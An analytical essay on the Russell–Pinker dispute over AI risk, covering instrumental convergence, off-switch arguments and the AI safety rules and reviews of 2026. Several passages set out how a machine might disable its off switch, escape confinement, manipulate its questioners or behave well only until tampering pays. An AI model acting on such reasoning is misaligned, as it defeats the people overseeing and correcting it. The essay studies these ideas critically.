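# Stuart Russell's reply to Steven Pinker in Human Compatible

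## What Pinker had argued and where Russell answered him

*Human Compatible* (2019), by Stuart Russell, is about superintelligence and how people might keep control of it. A superintelligence is a machine that makes better decisions than humans across the full range of real-world matters. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote with Peter Norvig a textbook on artificial intelligence that more than 1,300 universities use. In the sixth chapter, "The Not-So-Great AI Debate", he answers people who think the danger from such machines is negligible. One of them is Steven Pinker, an experimental psychologist at Harvard known for popular books on language, human nature and progress. Pinker had argued since 2015 that fears of runaway machines rest on a confusion about what intelligence is.

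Russell wants to replace what he calls the standard model of design, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds whatever behaviour achieves it best. The King Midas problem is the harm a machine does by achieving exactly the objective people gave it, when that objective omits something they value. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he lost his food and his family when the wish was granted. In an example from Russell's book, someone gives a very capable machine the sole objective of curing cancer. Inducing tumours in the whole population then counts as a good plan, because it provides enough experimental subjects.

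A final goal, here the cure, is one that a system pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one that the system pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Staying switched on is an example, because it helps a machine finish almost any task.

### The texts

Pinker first made his case in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), a short essay for the website Edge, which had asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. He called the fears of the time a waste of emotional energy, closer to the Y2K bug than to the Manhattan Project. He took up the subject again in "Existential Threats", a chapter of his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and Popular Science published a version of the part on AI that spring as *We're told to fear robots*. His fullest version of the case is *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, a chapter in *Possible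 Minds* (2019), which John Brockman edited around the work of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Pinker thought Wiener's belief that norms and institutions steer a society should have eased his fear of the machines.

Russell's book came out on 8 October 2019. In the same month, the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* printed his adaptation of chapter 6, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He was replying to Pinker, who had recently quoted him as an ally. Russell had once remarked that civil engineers do not speak of building bridges that stay up, because staying up is part of what they mean by a bridge. Pinker's 2018 article cites this remark as evidence that safe AI is simply AI.

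Russell answers Pinker at three places in the chapter. On page 158 of the Viking edition, he disputes the claim that a "culture of safety" will deal with the risks. The phrase comes from Pinker's *Possible Minds* essay. On pages 165–166, he takes up the charge, from the Edge essay, that people who fear AI project an "alpha-male psychology" onto it. On pages 168–169, he discusses whether an intelligent machine could misunderstand what people want. Pinker had called stories that depend on such a mistake "self-refuting". The version of the reply in *IEEE Spectrum* shortens the passages on safety and alpha males and omits the one on misunderstanding.

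### Pinker's case

Pinker begins by defining intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal. He argues that the goal has to come from somewhere else, so a system can have any level of intelligence without wanting anything in particular. He credits this distinction to David Hume. Russell accepts it too, which is important for the later parts of the dispute.

Pinker argues that people expect an intelligent machine to seize power because the most intelligent creature they know, the human being, is a product of natural selection, which is a competition. In human brains, he says, reasoning comes with a desire to beat rivals and amass resources, but a designed system need not have that desire. He notes in the Popular Science piece that jet planes fly better than eagles, yet nobody expects them to swoop down on cattle. He adds that a machine's mind could just as easily resemble that of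 the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that willingly barbecue themselves for people to eat.

Pinker also denies that intelligence comes in amounts. In his *Possible Minds* essay, he calls it "a contraption of gadgets", a collection of modules that each contain knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. People have modules for finding food, charming mates and bringing up children. Computers can share some human skills, such as recognising faces, and have others that no human has, such as simulating the climate. On this view, it is unclear what it would mean for machines to pass "human level", and an "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, able to solve any problem is a fantasy. Pinker likens it to Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every particle and calculates the future from them.

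Pinker argues that any real intelligence has to acquire knowledge by forming explanations and testing them against the world, one domain at a time. This limits how fast it can learn, because a faster processor does not speed up real-world tests. Reading the entire internet would not make a machine omniscient either, since even a vast amount of data is finite.

Pinker also argues that the machine would need human help. To run on better chips, it would have to get them made, and he cites the computer scientist Ramez Naam's list of what that takes: fabrication plants, enormous amounts of energy, materials from all over the world, airlocks and specialised equipment. Without human cooperation, a power-hungry system remains "an impotent brain in a vat". Pinker accepts that one can imagine a malevolent computer that controls everything and that no one can tamper with, but his advice is not to build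 one.

Pinker's last argument is that engineers introduce a technology gradually, test it, and correct what goes wrong. He wrote in 2015 that robot builders would need no new moral philosophy to do this, only the common sense that went into table saws and food processors. By 2019 he had extended the argument from engineers to whole societies and supported it with the long decline in accident deaths.

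Pinker's points are stronger together, so he does not have to show that any one of them would prevent a disaster on its own. If a machine has no motive for conquest, the remaining danger is an accident. If knowledge comes slowly and people control the supplies, the accident should also unfold slowly, and somebody should have time to notice and correct it. This still requires people to be watching and willing to act on what they see.

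Pinker granted in his Edge essay that a machine could in principle surpass the human mind, but he doubted that anybody would have a sustained economic reason to build one. In 2018 he added that he knew of no project to create AGI. This part of his case has held up worst, as several of the richest companies in the world now name AGI as their aim. His description of AI systems as idiot savants, helpless outside the one problem their makers set them, suited the programs of 2018 far better than it suits the general-purpose models of 2026.

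### Russell's case, and the claims he met under another name

Russell argues that a machine can be dangerous without malice or a desire for power, because people cannot write down everything they care about. A machine that optimises an incomplete list gives no weight to whatever the list omits, and the more capable the machine is, the more its plans affect those omitted things. It will also tend to prevent people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve its objective once it is off. Russell concludes that the standard model, in which people give machines fixed objectives, is bad engineering. He proposes replacing it with machines that are uncertain what people want and have to keep learning it from them.

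The chapter does not answer Pinker's other three claims under his name. These concern the scale of intelligence, the pace of knowledge and the dependence on human help. Russell does answer a claim similar to the one about scale, made by Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*. Kelly had written that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. Russell replies that a machine could exceed people on every dimension that matters, but that his argument does not require this. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than humans, even for strings of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. That would not help the chimpanzees, who survive because humans allow it. The reviewer in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, who quotes the passage, describes the flaw in Kelly's argument as "proving too much": if the argument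 worked, it would also establish something plainly false.

The chimpanzee comparison answers Pinker only in part. It shows that one kind of creature can have a decisive advantage over another without any single scale to measure it on, so the lack of a scale does not protect us. But Pinker's doubt goes a little deeper than Kelly's. He thinks there is no general power to increase, only particular skills that somebody has to build or learn, and the comparison does not explain how a machine would acquire enough of them.

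Russell supplied much of the missing explanation in June 2020, when he debated Pinker on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). He agreed that there is no single continuum and said there did not have to be one. In the board game Go, at which machines had left humans far behind, the whole board is visible, the rules are known, and a player chooses from a couple of hundred legal moves in a game that lasts a couple of hundred moves. In ordinary life, much of what matters is hidden and many of the rules have to be learned. A human body has about 600 muscles, each of which it could in principle work some ten times a second, and people make plans that run for years. AI research, as Russell described it, relaxes such restrictions while trying to keep the quality of the decisions superhuman. Generality on this account is the absence of restrictions,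 so the idea of more generality does not depend on a magic substance. He called the end point conceivable and was careful not to call it imminent. This answers Pinker better than the chimpanzee example does, because Pinker had asked for a mechanism.

Pinker replied that comparisons with chimpanzees, or with armies that outthink their enemies, assume the cleverer party will be a competitor. That is a fair objection about motive, but it doesn't restore the claim about scale.

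He made the same claim to the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson two years later. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), which Aaronson published on his blog, Pinker called the concept of general intelligence "meaningless" because there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. Aaronson asked Pinker to consider a simulation of Einstein's brain, run a thousand times faster and joined by thousands of similar copies of other great minds. Aaronson argued that anyone who believes, as Pinker does, that thinking is computation must accept that this is possible in principle, and that most people would call the result superintelligent. Pinker replied that Einstein's brilliance had not extended to world government, and that speeding up his opinions would not improve them.

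In the sequel, Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compared "superintelligence" with "superpower". He argued that anybody can define Superman's abilities and would recognise them on sight, but that no physiology called "superpower" exists and scaling up steroids will not produce it. Aaronson noticed that Pinker's argument had changed, since the claim that something would be recognisable but cannot be built is a prediction about engineering. He saw no reason why the human brain, which had to fit through a birth canal and run on very little energy, should be anywhere near the physical limit. Aaronson's argument seems stronger. Pinker's analysis is a good warning against treating intelligence as a substance that can simply be increased, but it gives no estimate of how many skills one machine can combine.

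The claim about the pace of knowledge has held up better. Pinker gave Aaronson two reasons why speeding up a scientist a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold. The first is that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a constant gain in speed extends the search only slightly. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of candidates, for instance, a thousandfold gain extends the search by about ten bits, since 2^10 is 1,024. Aaronson answered that this misses his example, because a simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's talent for skipping most of the candidates. The second reason is that accelerators, space probes and clinical trials take just as long however fast the scientist thinks. Aaronson had already conceded that his fast Einstein would have to wait a very long time, by its own clock, for laboratory results.

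Russell made a similar concession in the Future of Life Institute debate. He said that some of the powers worried people imagine are "nonphysical", such as predicting what a particular person will be saying at a given millisecond a century from now. But he did not agree that a machine with serious global effects is impossible. A general can lose to an opponent that anticipates each of his plans and acts before he has time to think, even if the opponent doesn't know about every particle. Pinker's limit therefore counts against stories in which a computer becomes all-powerful in an afternoon, but Russell's argument does not depend on those stories, and the limit does not rule out a slower version of the danger.

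Russell's chapter bears on Pinker's brain in a vat only through the off switch. People can no more "just switch it off", he writes, than they can beat the Go program AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares. This assumes a machine that can already act in the world, but Pinker was asking how it would get that far. The reviewer at Slate Star Codex found a more direct answer in the book's picture of the future. If nearly everybody uses AI for nearly everything, confining it to a box is about as practical as confining electricity, and people cooperate with it willingly because it is useful.

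In 2020 Russell added an analogy from the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who suggests viewing the fossil fuel industry as a machine that maximises profit. Its components are people, it ignores harms that do not appear in its accounts, and in Russell's view it has outwitted the rest of humanity. Pinker said a simpler explanation is that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. He may well be right about the cause, but his explanation implies that people cooperated for a century with something that was harming them because it gave them what they wanted in the meantime. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people would not help a dangerous system.

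### Have they changed their minds?

Neither man has given up his main position, though both have shifted. Pinker admitted to Aaronson in 2022 that large language models had refuted his intuitions about what such networks could do. In a Quillette interview after October 2023, *There's Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History*, he went further and said they had reached a competence in grammar he would have thought unlikely. He still dismissed the extinction scenarios, but he now allowed that ruinous single-mindedness is "the kind of stupidity you might have" in one network trained towards one goal, with its methods spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read. He hoped for hybrid systems with explicit goals and constraints. This is closer to Russell's view than anything Pinker had published by 2019, because it blames a prevailing way of building AI, which the industry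 still uses. In October 2025, his complaints to *The Times* were about invented facts and "third rate" office work (James Marriott, *Steven Pinker*, 2025).

Russell has become more alarmed. In 2020 he expected superintelligence by the end of the century but did not find it "particularly plausible" that it would destroy humanity, since there would probably be early warnings and people would respond with a solution or strict limits. More recently, in NDTV's undated video item *Significant Chance Of Causing Human Extinction*, he gives the warning in its title. According to the published summary of a December 2025 interview, The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), extinction-level risks are five to ten years away unless governments regulate effectively and developers change how they design the systems. He is making the same argument as in 2019, but he seems less confident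 that people would heed the warnings.

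## Would a culture of safety supply the safeguards?

In his 2015 Edge essay, Pinker trusted engineers to make AI safe because they had common sense and plenty of time. He found it bizarre to think that people who build robots would not add safeguards as they went along. He wrote that human-level AI was still 15 to 25 years away, as it always had been, and that progress was "hype-defyingly slow". People would therefore be able to find and correct the faults in each small advance. He thought a machine could sacrifice human safety to some other goal only if AI arrived faster than anyone could design precautions.

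By 2019, in *Possible Minds*, Pinker was arguing from the record of whole societies. Around 1900, he wrote, Western countries put up with shocking rates of death and mutilation in factories, homes and transport. As people came to value human life more, governments and engineers studied the accident figures and changed regulations, devices and designs. Death rates from such accidents have since fallen by more than 95 per cent, and often by 99, from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Pinker calls the habits behind this decline a culture of safety, and he complains that people who warn about AI write as if this change had never happened.

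Engineers achieved these impressive figures by learning from a great many accidents. A badly guarded saw injures one person at a time, and the manufacturer can put a better guard on the next model. That method should work for most everyday faults in AI systems. It is much less useful against the faults that worry Russell, which do all their damage the first time or occur in a machine that resists correction.

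### Russell's reply

Russell answers under the heading "Silence", just after criticising Robert Atkinson, the director of a technology think tank. Atkinson suggested in 2015 that talk of risk would make AI research lose its funding. Russell presents Pinker's view as a more optimistic version of Atkinson's argument. By Russell's account, Pinker thinks the culture of safety will eliminate all serious risks from AI, so it is "inappropriate and counterproductive" to call attention to them.

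Russell notes that this advanced culture of safety led to Chernobyl, Fukushima and "runaway global warming". He is willing to set those failures aside. His main objection is that a culture of safety consists of people who point out how something could fail and then find ways to prevent it. With AI, he adds, the standard model is the failure mode. He says that telling people not to mention a failure because the culture will fix it is like telling the witnesses of a hit-and-run not to call an ambulance because someone will call one. In the *IEEE Spectrum* version, Russell leaves out the ambulance comparison and says that a culture of safety identifies and prevents failures "when it works".

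Russell's three disasters are not equally good evidence. Chernobyl is the weakest, because it happened in the Soviet Union and Pinker's essay defends open societies, in which bad news can reach the people in charge. Fukushima is harder for Pinker to explain because, as Russell said in the 2020 debate, nobody could call the Japanese nuclear industry unsophisticated or unconcerned with safety. Global warming is the hardest. The harm builds up slowly, comes from something people want to buy, and mostly never appears in accident statistics. An AI system that did gradual, profitable damage would be more like a coal-fired power station than a table saw, which causes sudden, obvious injuries.

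### Did Pinker ask for silence?

Russell's paraphrase goes further than the only text he cites for it, Pinker's essay in *Possible Minds*. Pinker does not say there that it is inappropriate or counterproductive to call attention to the risks of AI. His complaint about people "sowing panic" is about terrorism. He says fears of suitcase bombs and home-made bioweapons push governments into useless surveillance. He also says that technology has become progressively safer and that AI is a technology like any other, but he does not promise that all serious risks will disappear.

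*Enlightenment Now* supports Russell better. In a newspaper essay adapted from the book, Pinker argues that false alarms about catastrophes can themselves be catastrophic. American fears of a nonexistent "missile gap" set off the 1960s nuclear arms race, and fears about Saddam Hussein's weapons served to justify the invasion of Iraq. People also have only so much money, brainpower and capacity for worry, so every exotic danger they consider draws attention away from climate change and nuclear war.

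His greatest worry is fatalism. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, a majority agreed that "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love".

Pinker counts destruction by AI among the imaginary dangers and again compares it to the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers fail when their two-digit years rolled over to 00 in 2000. He writes that the world spent about a hundred billion dollars on preparations, and that many countries and small businesses that had done nothing had no trouble.

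So "counterproductive" fairly summarizes what Pinker had published by 2018, though Russell cites the wrong text for it. "Inappropriate" is less fair, because Pinker wanted a "judicious look" at threats. In *Enlightenment Wars* (2019), he denied that progress means people can stop worrying and wrote that how the future turns out depends entirely on what we do now. He objects to this particular alarm because he thinks it is false.

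That weakens the ambulance comparison. The bystander assumes that somebody else has phoned, but Pinker thinks that nobody has been run over and that false calls are keeping the line busy. The comparison works against anyone who accepts the danger and leaves it to others, and Pinker comes close to this when he relies on the culture of safety to deal with whatever risks there are. But it does not show that the danger is real, so Russell needs the rest of his book to argue that.

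### The costs of worry

In the Future of Life Institute debate, Pinker argued that fear can make people abandon useful technologies. He said the catastrophe of nuclear power was that other countries had not built it on the scale France had, when it could have done so much to limit climate change. He said that Three Mile Island killed no one, that people died at Fukushima because of a botched evacuation, and that Chernobyl killed a fraction of the number who die every day from burning fossil fuels.

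Russell draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He writes that Italy gave up nuclear power in 1990 and that four other European countries have announced they will. Since 1990, countries have commissioned new plants at about a tenth of the rate before Chernobyl. He thinks people lost the benefits of nuclear power because the industry paid too little attention to the risks.

Pinker may well be right that the public overreacted, but by his own account accidents caused the fear. If the public overreacts to accidents, engineers have even more reason to prevent the first one, and therefore to listen to anyone who can describe how it might happen. Genetically modified crops, which Pinker also mentioned, are a better example for him, because worst-case fears alone led to bans and heavy regulation. Russell partly accepts this. In 2016, advisers to the British prime minister told Russell they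 feared that the AI debate would follow the European debate over modified crops and end in premature and overly restrictive rules. He writes that their concerns had "some validity".

Pinker also objected to people multiplying a tiny probability of extinction by an almost infinite loss and concluding that they must act. By that reasoning, he said, we should take precautions against the evolution of toxic killer gerbils. Russell replied that if we were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding toxic killer gerbils, it would be sensible to ask whether that was a good idea. His reply seems right, because his argument concerns something that companies are trying hard to build and does not depend on a vanishingly small probability.

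### Can engineers test for the danger?

Pinker's advice in 2020 was to "test the living daylights out of any system" before giving it control over anything. Russell doubted that tests could provide much confidence. He recalled that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed a fault that made some answers wrong. The famous Pentium fault was actually in division, but this doesn't affect his argument. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification, would have found the fault.

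An AI system is much harder to check, because its designers need to know both that its calculations are correct and that the machine and the world together will develop in ways that people will be pleased about. Russell said that testing for this would require simulating the entire world and all the ways the system could use it.

Pinker answered that the machine would face the same complexity. If engineers cannot foresee everything it might do, he argued, it cannot foresee everything people might do, and so it will not be superintelligent in the way the stories require. This argument has some merit, but the machine needs to find only one plan that works, while the testers need to rule out every plan that would do serious harm. Pinker also predicted that such a system would show "various forms of error and stupidity", but these could be dangerous if it were already in charge of something important.

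Russell's best example came in his closing statement, so Pinker had no turn to reply. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, had told him that there was really no risk, since only a very foolish company would give a powerful system the wrong goal and release it worldwide. Russell asked whether he meant something like optimising click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items a site shows. LeCun said Facebook had stopped using click-through years ago. Russell asked why, and LeCun said click-through was the incorrect objective.

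Russell explains in his book that an algorithm can get more clicks by showing people what they like or by changing them until their clicks are easier to predict, and that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, a far larger claim than he supports there, but the anecdote does not depend on that claim. A company with some of the best AI researchers in the world gave the wrong objective to a system that affected a vast number of people. The company then noticed and changed course, as Pinker would expect, but only after deployment.

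In the debate, Pinker said he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of the AI community, which might need warning against building a "superoptimizer". He still thought examples such as the cancer experiments were too far-fetched to belong to ordinary safety engineering. Russell conceded that early warnings would probably prevent extinction, a position close to Pinker's own view of how societies behave.

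But Russell insisted that somebody has to describe a failure before anyone can guard against it. When engineers propose to cool a reactor with molten sodium, he said, people are allowed to ask what happens if the sodium meets the water on the turbine side. He compared ruling out such questions to the behavior of the Communist Party committee at Chernobyl, which kept asserting that nothing bad was happening.

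### Russell as a witness for Pinker

In the debate, Pinker also used Russell's own remark about bridges against him, again concluding that safe AI is "just AI". But bridge builders can take safety for granted because they know how to work out whether a bridge will stand. Russell said in the same conversation that AI researchers "do not have a clue" how to get close to a true account of what people want. The bridge remark makes more sense as a description of what AI engineering ought to become.

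Pinker had already gone further in *Enlightenment Now*, where he listed Russell among the experts who are "publicly skeptical" that advanced AI threatens an existential catastrophe. Torres (2019), a philosopher who studies threats to human survival, compared this to calling Darwin a creationist in *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*. Torres asked Russell about it by email, and Russell agreed that it was "an incorrect characterization".

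Pinker defended the list in a letter that the biologist Jerry Coyne published on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. He pointed out that Russell had written that there were "reasons for optimism" and had named five ways people would manage the risks. To Pinker, these looked like reasons why the fears had been misconceived in the first place. He accused Russell of a common move, imagining an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards and then announcing that we must have them. "Well, yes; that's the point," he wrote, adding that even his food processor has a safety guard.

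This is a weak defence of the list, because someone who expects people to deal with a danger, provided they take it seriously, is not sceptical about the danger. The letter does show how the mistake could have happened. Pinker assumes that engineers will add the safeguards anyway, so he interprets Russell's demand for them as a concession.

The mathematician Olle Häggström took Torres's side in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk* (2019), which describes the whole chapter on existential threats as full of bad scholarship. He had written a paper with Torres, so he is not independent. He does not discuss Russell's place on the list, but Russell's own email settles that question.

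### The safeguards of 2026

Pinker's claim that there would be plenty of time has proved wrong. AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. He was right that companies would develop the technology in increments, but the increments come quickly. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis covered Google DeepMind's fourth new model in seven weeks (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). This pace leaves little time to learn from one version before the next arrives.

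Pinker's prediction about institutions has been more accurate. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks for handling severe risks and to report safety incidents within 15 days. New York will require similar frameworks from 1 January 2027, with critical incidents reported within 72 hours, according to The Paypers (November 2026), in *New York RAISE Act*. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), describes the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028. The process that Pinker credits with making factories and cars safer relies on incident reports. The penalties are mild, though: New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the companies covered, which all have revenues above $500 million.

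Outside reviewers have also begun to check what companies say about their own safety. *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by the evaluation group METR (October 2026), examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended aims. METR's best guess was that the claim was true as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards or training. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

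Pinker could fairly say that a published review of this kind is an example of the culture of safety in practice. But its findings weaken his argument, because he expected the safeguards to make the machines safe. If the machines are safe mainly because they are not capable enough to be dangerous, that protection will shrink as they become more capable.

A month later, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back. Employees' beliefs are weaker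 evidence than a published test, but the report suggests that people inside the companies are looking for failures and speaking up about them, as both Pinker and Russell would want. However, the companies had built the models before they knew how to control them, which Pinker had thought it absurd to expect of engineers.

It is harder to say whether the new safeguards came from the warnings. From Pinker's history of safety, we would expect regulations to follow accidents. But the three states passed their laws before AI had caused any disaster comparable to Chernobyl, and California's law counts a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk. Legislators cannot have got that idea from accident statistics, and it is much more likely that they got it from people who had spent years describing the possibility.

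By 2020, Russell had seen opinion shift in his own field. That year he quoted a letter from a former president of the AAAI, the field's main scientific association, who wrote that everyone had thought Russell was nuts five years earlier, but he had been right. None of this proves that the warnings caused the laws, since politicians had other reasons to regulate AI and companies had commercial reasons to look responsible. But the order of events fits Russell's account better than Pinker's. Russell notes in *Human Compatible* that nuclear physicists did not have to write books to persuade the public that enriched uranium was dangerous, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already shown it.

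## Is the wish for power a male trait or a by-product of having goals?

In the Edge essay, Pinker says that engineers will build safeguards into their machines as they go along, then asks whether an intelligent system would deliberately disable them. He answers, "Why would it want to?" People who expect this, he says, "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence" when they assume that a very clever robot would try to depose its masters or take over the world.

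Pinker supports this by arguing that natural selection produced history's despots and serial killers by shaping "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate". He also finds it telling that many "techno-prophets" never consider that AI might "naturally develop along female lines", good at solving problems but with no desire to annihilate innocents or dominate civilisation.

The evolutionary argument is sound, but it removes only one reason for expecting a machine to seek power, which is that clever humans often do. The only other reason Pinker considers in his essay is that an evil genius might build an army of robots, and he thinks such a person would probably fail for lack of loyal and competent accomplices. Russell thinks an ordinary task can also give a machine a dangerous motive.

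Pinker's remark about AI developing along female lines is harder to defend. Natural selection shaped women's minds too, so by his own argument there is no more reason to expect a machine to resemble women than men. Perhaps he only meant that half of humanity is intelligent without craving conquest, which would show that intelligence doesn't require that craving. That is a fair point against anyone who thinks intelligence brings a lust for power. But women also want to stay alive and have money, which help with almost any goal, and Russell's reply is about wants of this kind.

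Pinker made the charge in a 2014 comment for Edge, where Häggström found it, and repeated it to Aaronson in 2022.

### What Russell left out of the quotation

Russell quotes the passage alongside a similar remark by LeCun, who sees no reason for AI to have instincts such as self-preservation unless people build them in. Russell introduces Pinker's version as a "gender-based analysis". The quotation begins with the alpha males, breaks off after "taking over the world", and resumes at "It's telling". The ellipsis omits three sentences in which Pinker separates intelligence from goals and attributes megalomania to natural selection. The remaining text is all about gender, which makes Russell's introduction look accurate, and someone reading page 166 would not learn that Pinker had given an argument.

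Russell was not hiding the missing text, since he quotes part of it on page 168. He takes Pinker's statement there that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself" as a sign that Pinker accepts the orthogonality thesis. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave that name to the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal (Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*). But Russell doesn't bring in the evolutionary argument on that page either. The magazine version omits the sentence about female lines, which makes the quotation fairer, although Russell still ends his reply with "regardless of its gender".

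The omission is unfair to Pinker, but it hardly affects the dispute. Russell's reply would have been the same even if he had quoted Pinker in full and accepted everything Pinker says about natural selection.

### Fetching the coffee

Russell replies that a machine will acquire desires for survival and resources as subgoals of whatever objective it has, whether or not people build them in. A machine that fetches coffee will avoid death even if it doesn't fear it, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. For the same reason, he thinks the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov didn't need to give his robots a law telling them to protect their own existence. A machine might also seek money without being greedy, because money is useful for many other things.

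Perhaps the best example in the book is a machine that only answers questions. Russell points out that if its objective is to give accurate answers in a reasonable time, it has an incentive to break out of its confinement and get more computing power, and to control the people who question it so that they ask only simple questions. This incentive to control people comes from the machine's objective and doesn't require alpha-male psychology.

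Russell credits the idea to Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher who published two papers on it in 2008. Omohundro called these tendencies "basic drives" and expected them in any advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. His list includes survival, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. It also includes keeping one's present goals, because an agent is less likely to achieve them if it lets somebody change them. Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug, noting that most people file a tax return but nobody says they have a drive to do it.

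His paper also opens with a warning against the mistake Pinker would later complain about. Bostrom borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who described old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had apparently not asked why a giant insect would be attracted to a human. Bostrom adds that an AI could be even less like us than the alien, which at least evolved. So one of the best-known writers on the danger of AI had made Pinker's point about evolution three years before the Edge essay, and he still thought there was a danger.

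To illustrate the argument, suppose the machine scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for failing. There is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way, and disabling the switch takes time and effort that lower its score by 0.02. Its expected score is 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 if it disables the switch. Disabling the switch is the better choice whenever the score lost by doing so is less than the chance of a shutdown multiplied by the value of the delivery, which here is 0.1 × 1 = 0.10.

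If the chance of a shutdown is only 1 per cent, however, leaving the switch alone yields 0.99 and the machine has no reason to disable it. Russell therefore overstates his case a little when he calls disabling the switch a "necessary subgoal" of fetching coffee. Still, the machine in the first case needs no ambition or evolutionary history to decide to disable the switch, since it only has to compare 0.90 with 0.98.

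A machine that tampers with its off switch also risks getting caught. If a weak machine tries, it will probably be scrapped, so it serves its goal better by behaving. As the machine becomes more capable, the risk falls, and tampering can become the better way to pursue the same goal. Bostrom warns that a machine that cooperates only because cooperation suits its final goal would turn on people as soon as that stopped being true. Its owners would therefore learn less than they might hope from years of good behaviour.

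This argument assumes that the machine can work out that pressing the switch means no coffee, and that it can interfere with the switch. Its goal must also extend some way into the future, as Bostrom says, or surviving would not help achieve it. Finally, the machine must have no competing goal that counts against tampering. If the designers attach a penalty of 0.2 to interfering with the switch, disabling it yields only 0.78, so the machine leaves it alone.

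Russell argued in the Future of Life Institute debate that designers can keep adding prohibitions like that penalty, but the same argument will apply to whatever they have not thought of. A machine that must not touch its switch might lock the door, or take a route where nobody can reach it. He proposes making the machine uncertain whether its owner still wants the coffee. A designer who doubts this remedy can still use the penalty to make tampering with the switch less attractive, and Russell's argument includes no estimate of how often that would be enough.

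### The iPhone and the bee

Häggström put the argument to Pinker in person in October 2017, at a European Parliament workshop on whether it is rational to be optimistic about AI. The announcement by STOA (2017), the Parliament's office for assessing science and technology, listed Pinker as the keynote speaker. Four days after the workshop, Häggström (2017) wrote in *The AI meeting in Brussels last week* that he had explained there how self-preservation can emerge in an intelligent system without anybody programming it in. About twenty minutes later, Pinker asked why anyone would be so stupid as to program self-preservation at all costs into a machine.

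Häggström admits that this annoyed him slightly. This is only his account, but the question fits what Pinker wrote in 2015, when he also assumed that someone would have to put the motive into an AI. According to Häggström, Pinker also suggested again that an AI might turn out more female, with traits like compassion and motherhood, and that all would then be well. Häggström thought this barely more relevant than asking whether the next exoplanet will be male or female.

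By 2020 Pinker was familiar with the argument. In the Future of Life Institute debate, he described it as the claim that a machine with any goal must protect its own survival at all costs, called it fallacious, and gave two counterexamples. His iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet or letting the battery run down. When a bee stings someone, it loses its barbed stinger and dies, because evolution has programmed it to serve the colony and not itself.

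The iPhone is a poor test of Russell's argument, which concerns machines that pursue objectives by working out what their actions will lead to. An iPhone has no plan that a fall into the toilet would spoil, and it can neither foresee the fall nor avoid it, so it meets almost none of the conditions for the coffee calculation. The example does refute the broader idea that every complex system tries to keep itself going.

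Pinker made a better point in passing when he said that engineers could make a phone that whined and refused to work as its battery ran low, but "we wouldn't buy one". Customers do put pressure on companies to make obedient products. This pressure probably prevents a good deal of irritating behaviour, but it works less well against behaviour that customers don't notice. Customers may also want some of the persistence that makes a machine hard to stop. For example, a company that pays for a system to finish a long job overnight will want it to keep going when it meets an obstacle.

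The bee behaves as though it had a goal and gives up its life for it. Instrumental convergence allows for this, because an agent that values survival only as a means should give it up whenever dying serves its final goal better. If a bee's future work is worth 1 to the colony and driving off an intruder is worth 5, the colony gains from the sting even though it loses the bee. Bostrom claims only that agents would care about their survival "to some degree" and "under a fairly wide range of conditions". Pinker has refuted a stronger claim than Bostrom's, although Russell does invite the correction by writing that a machine will have these goals under "any objective".

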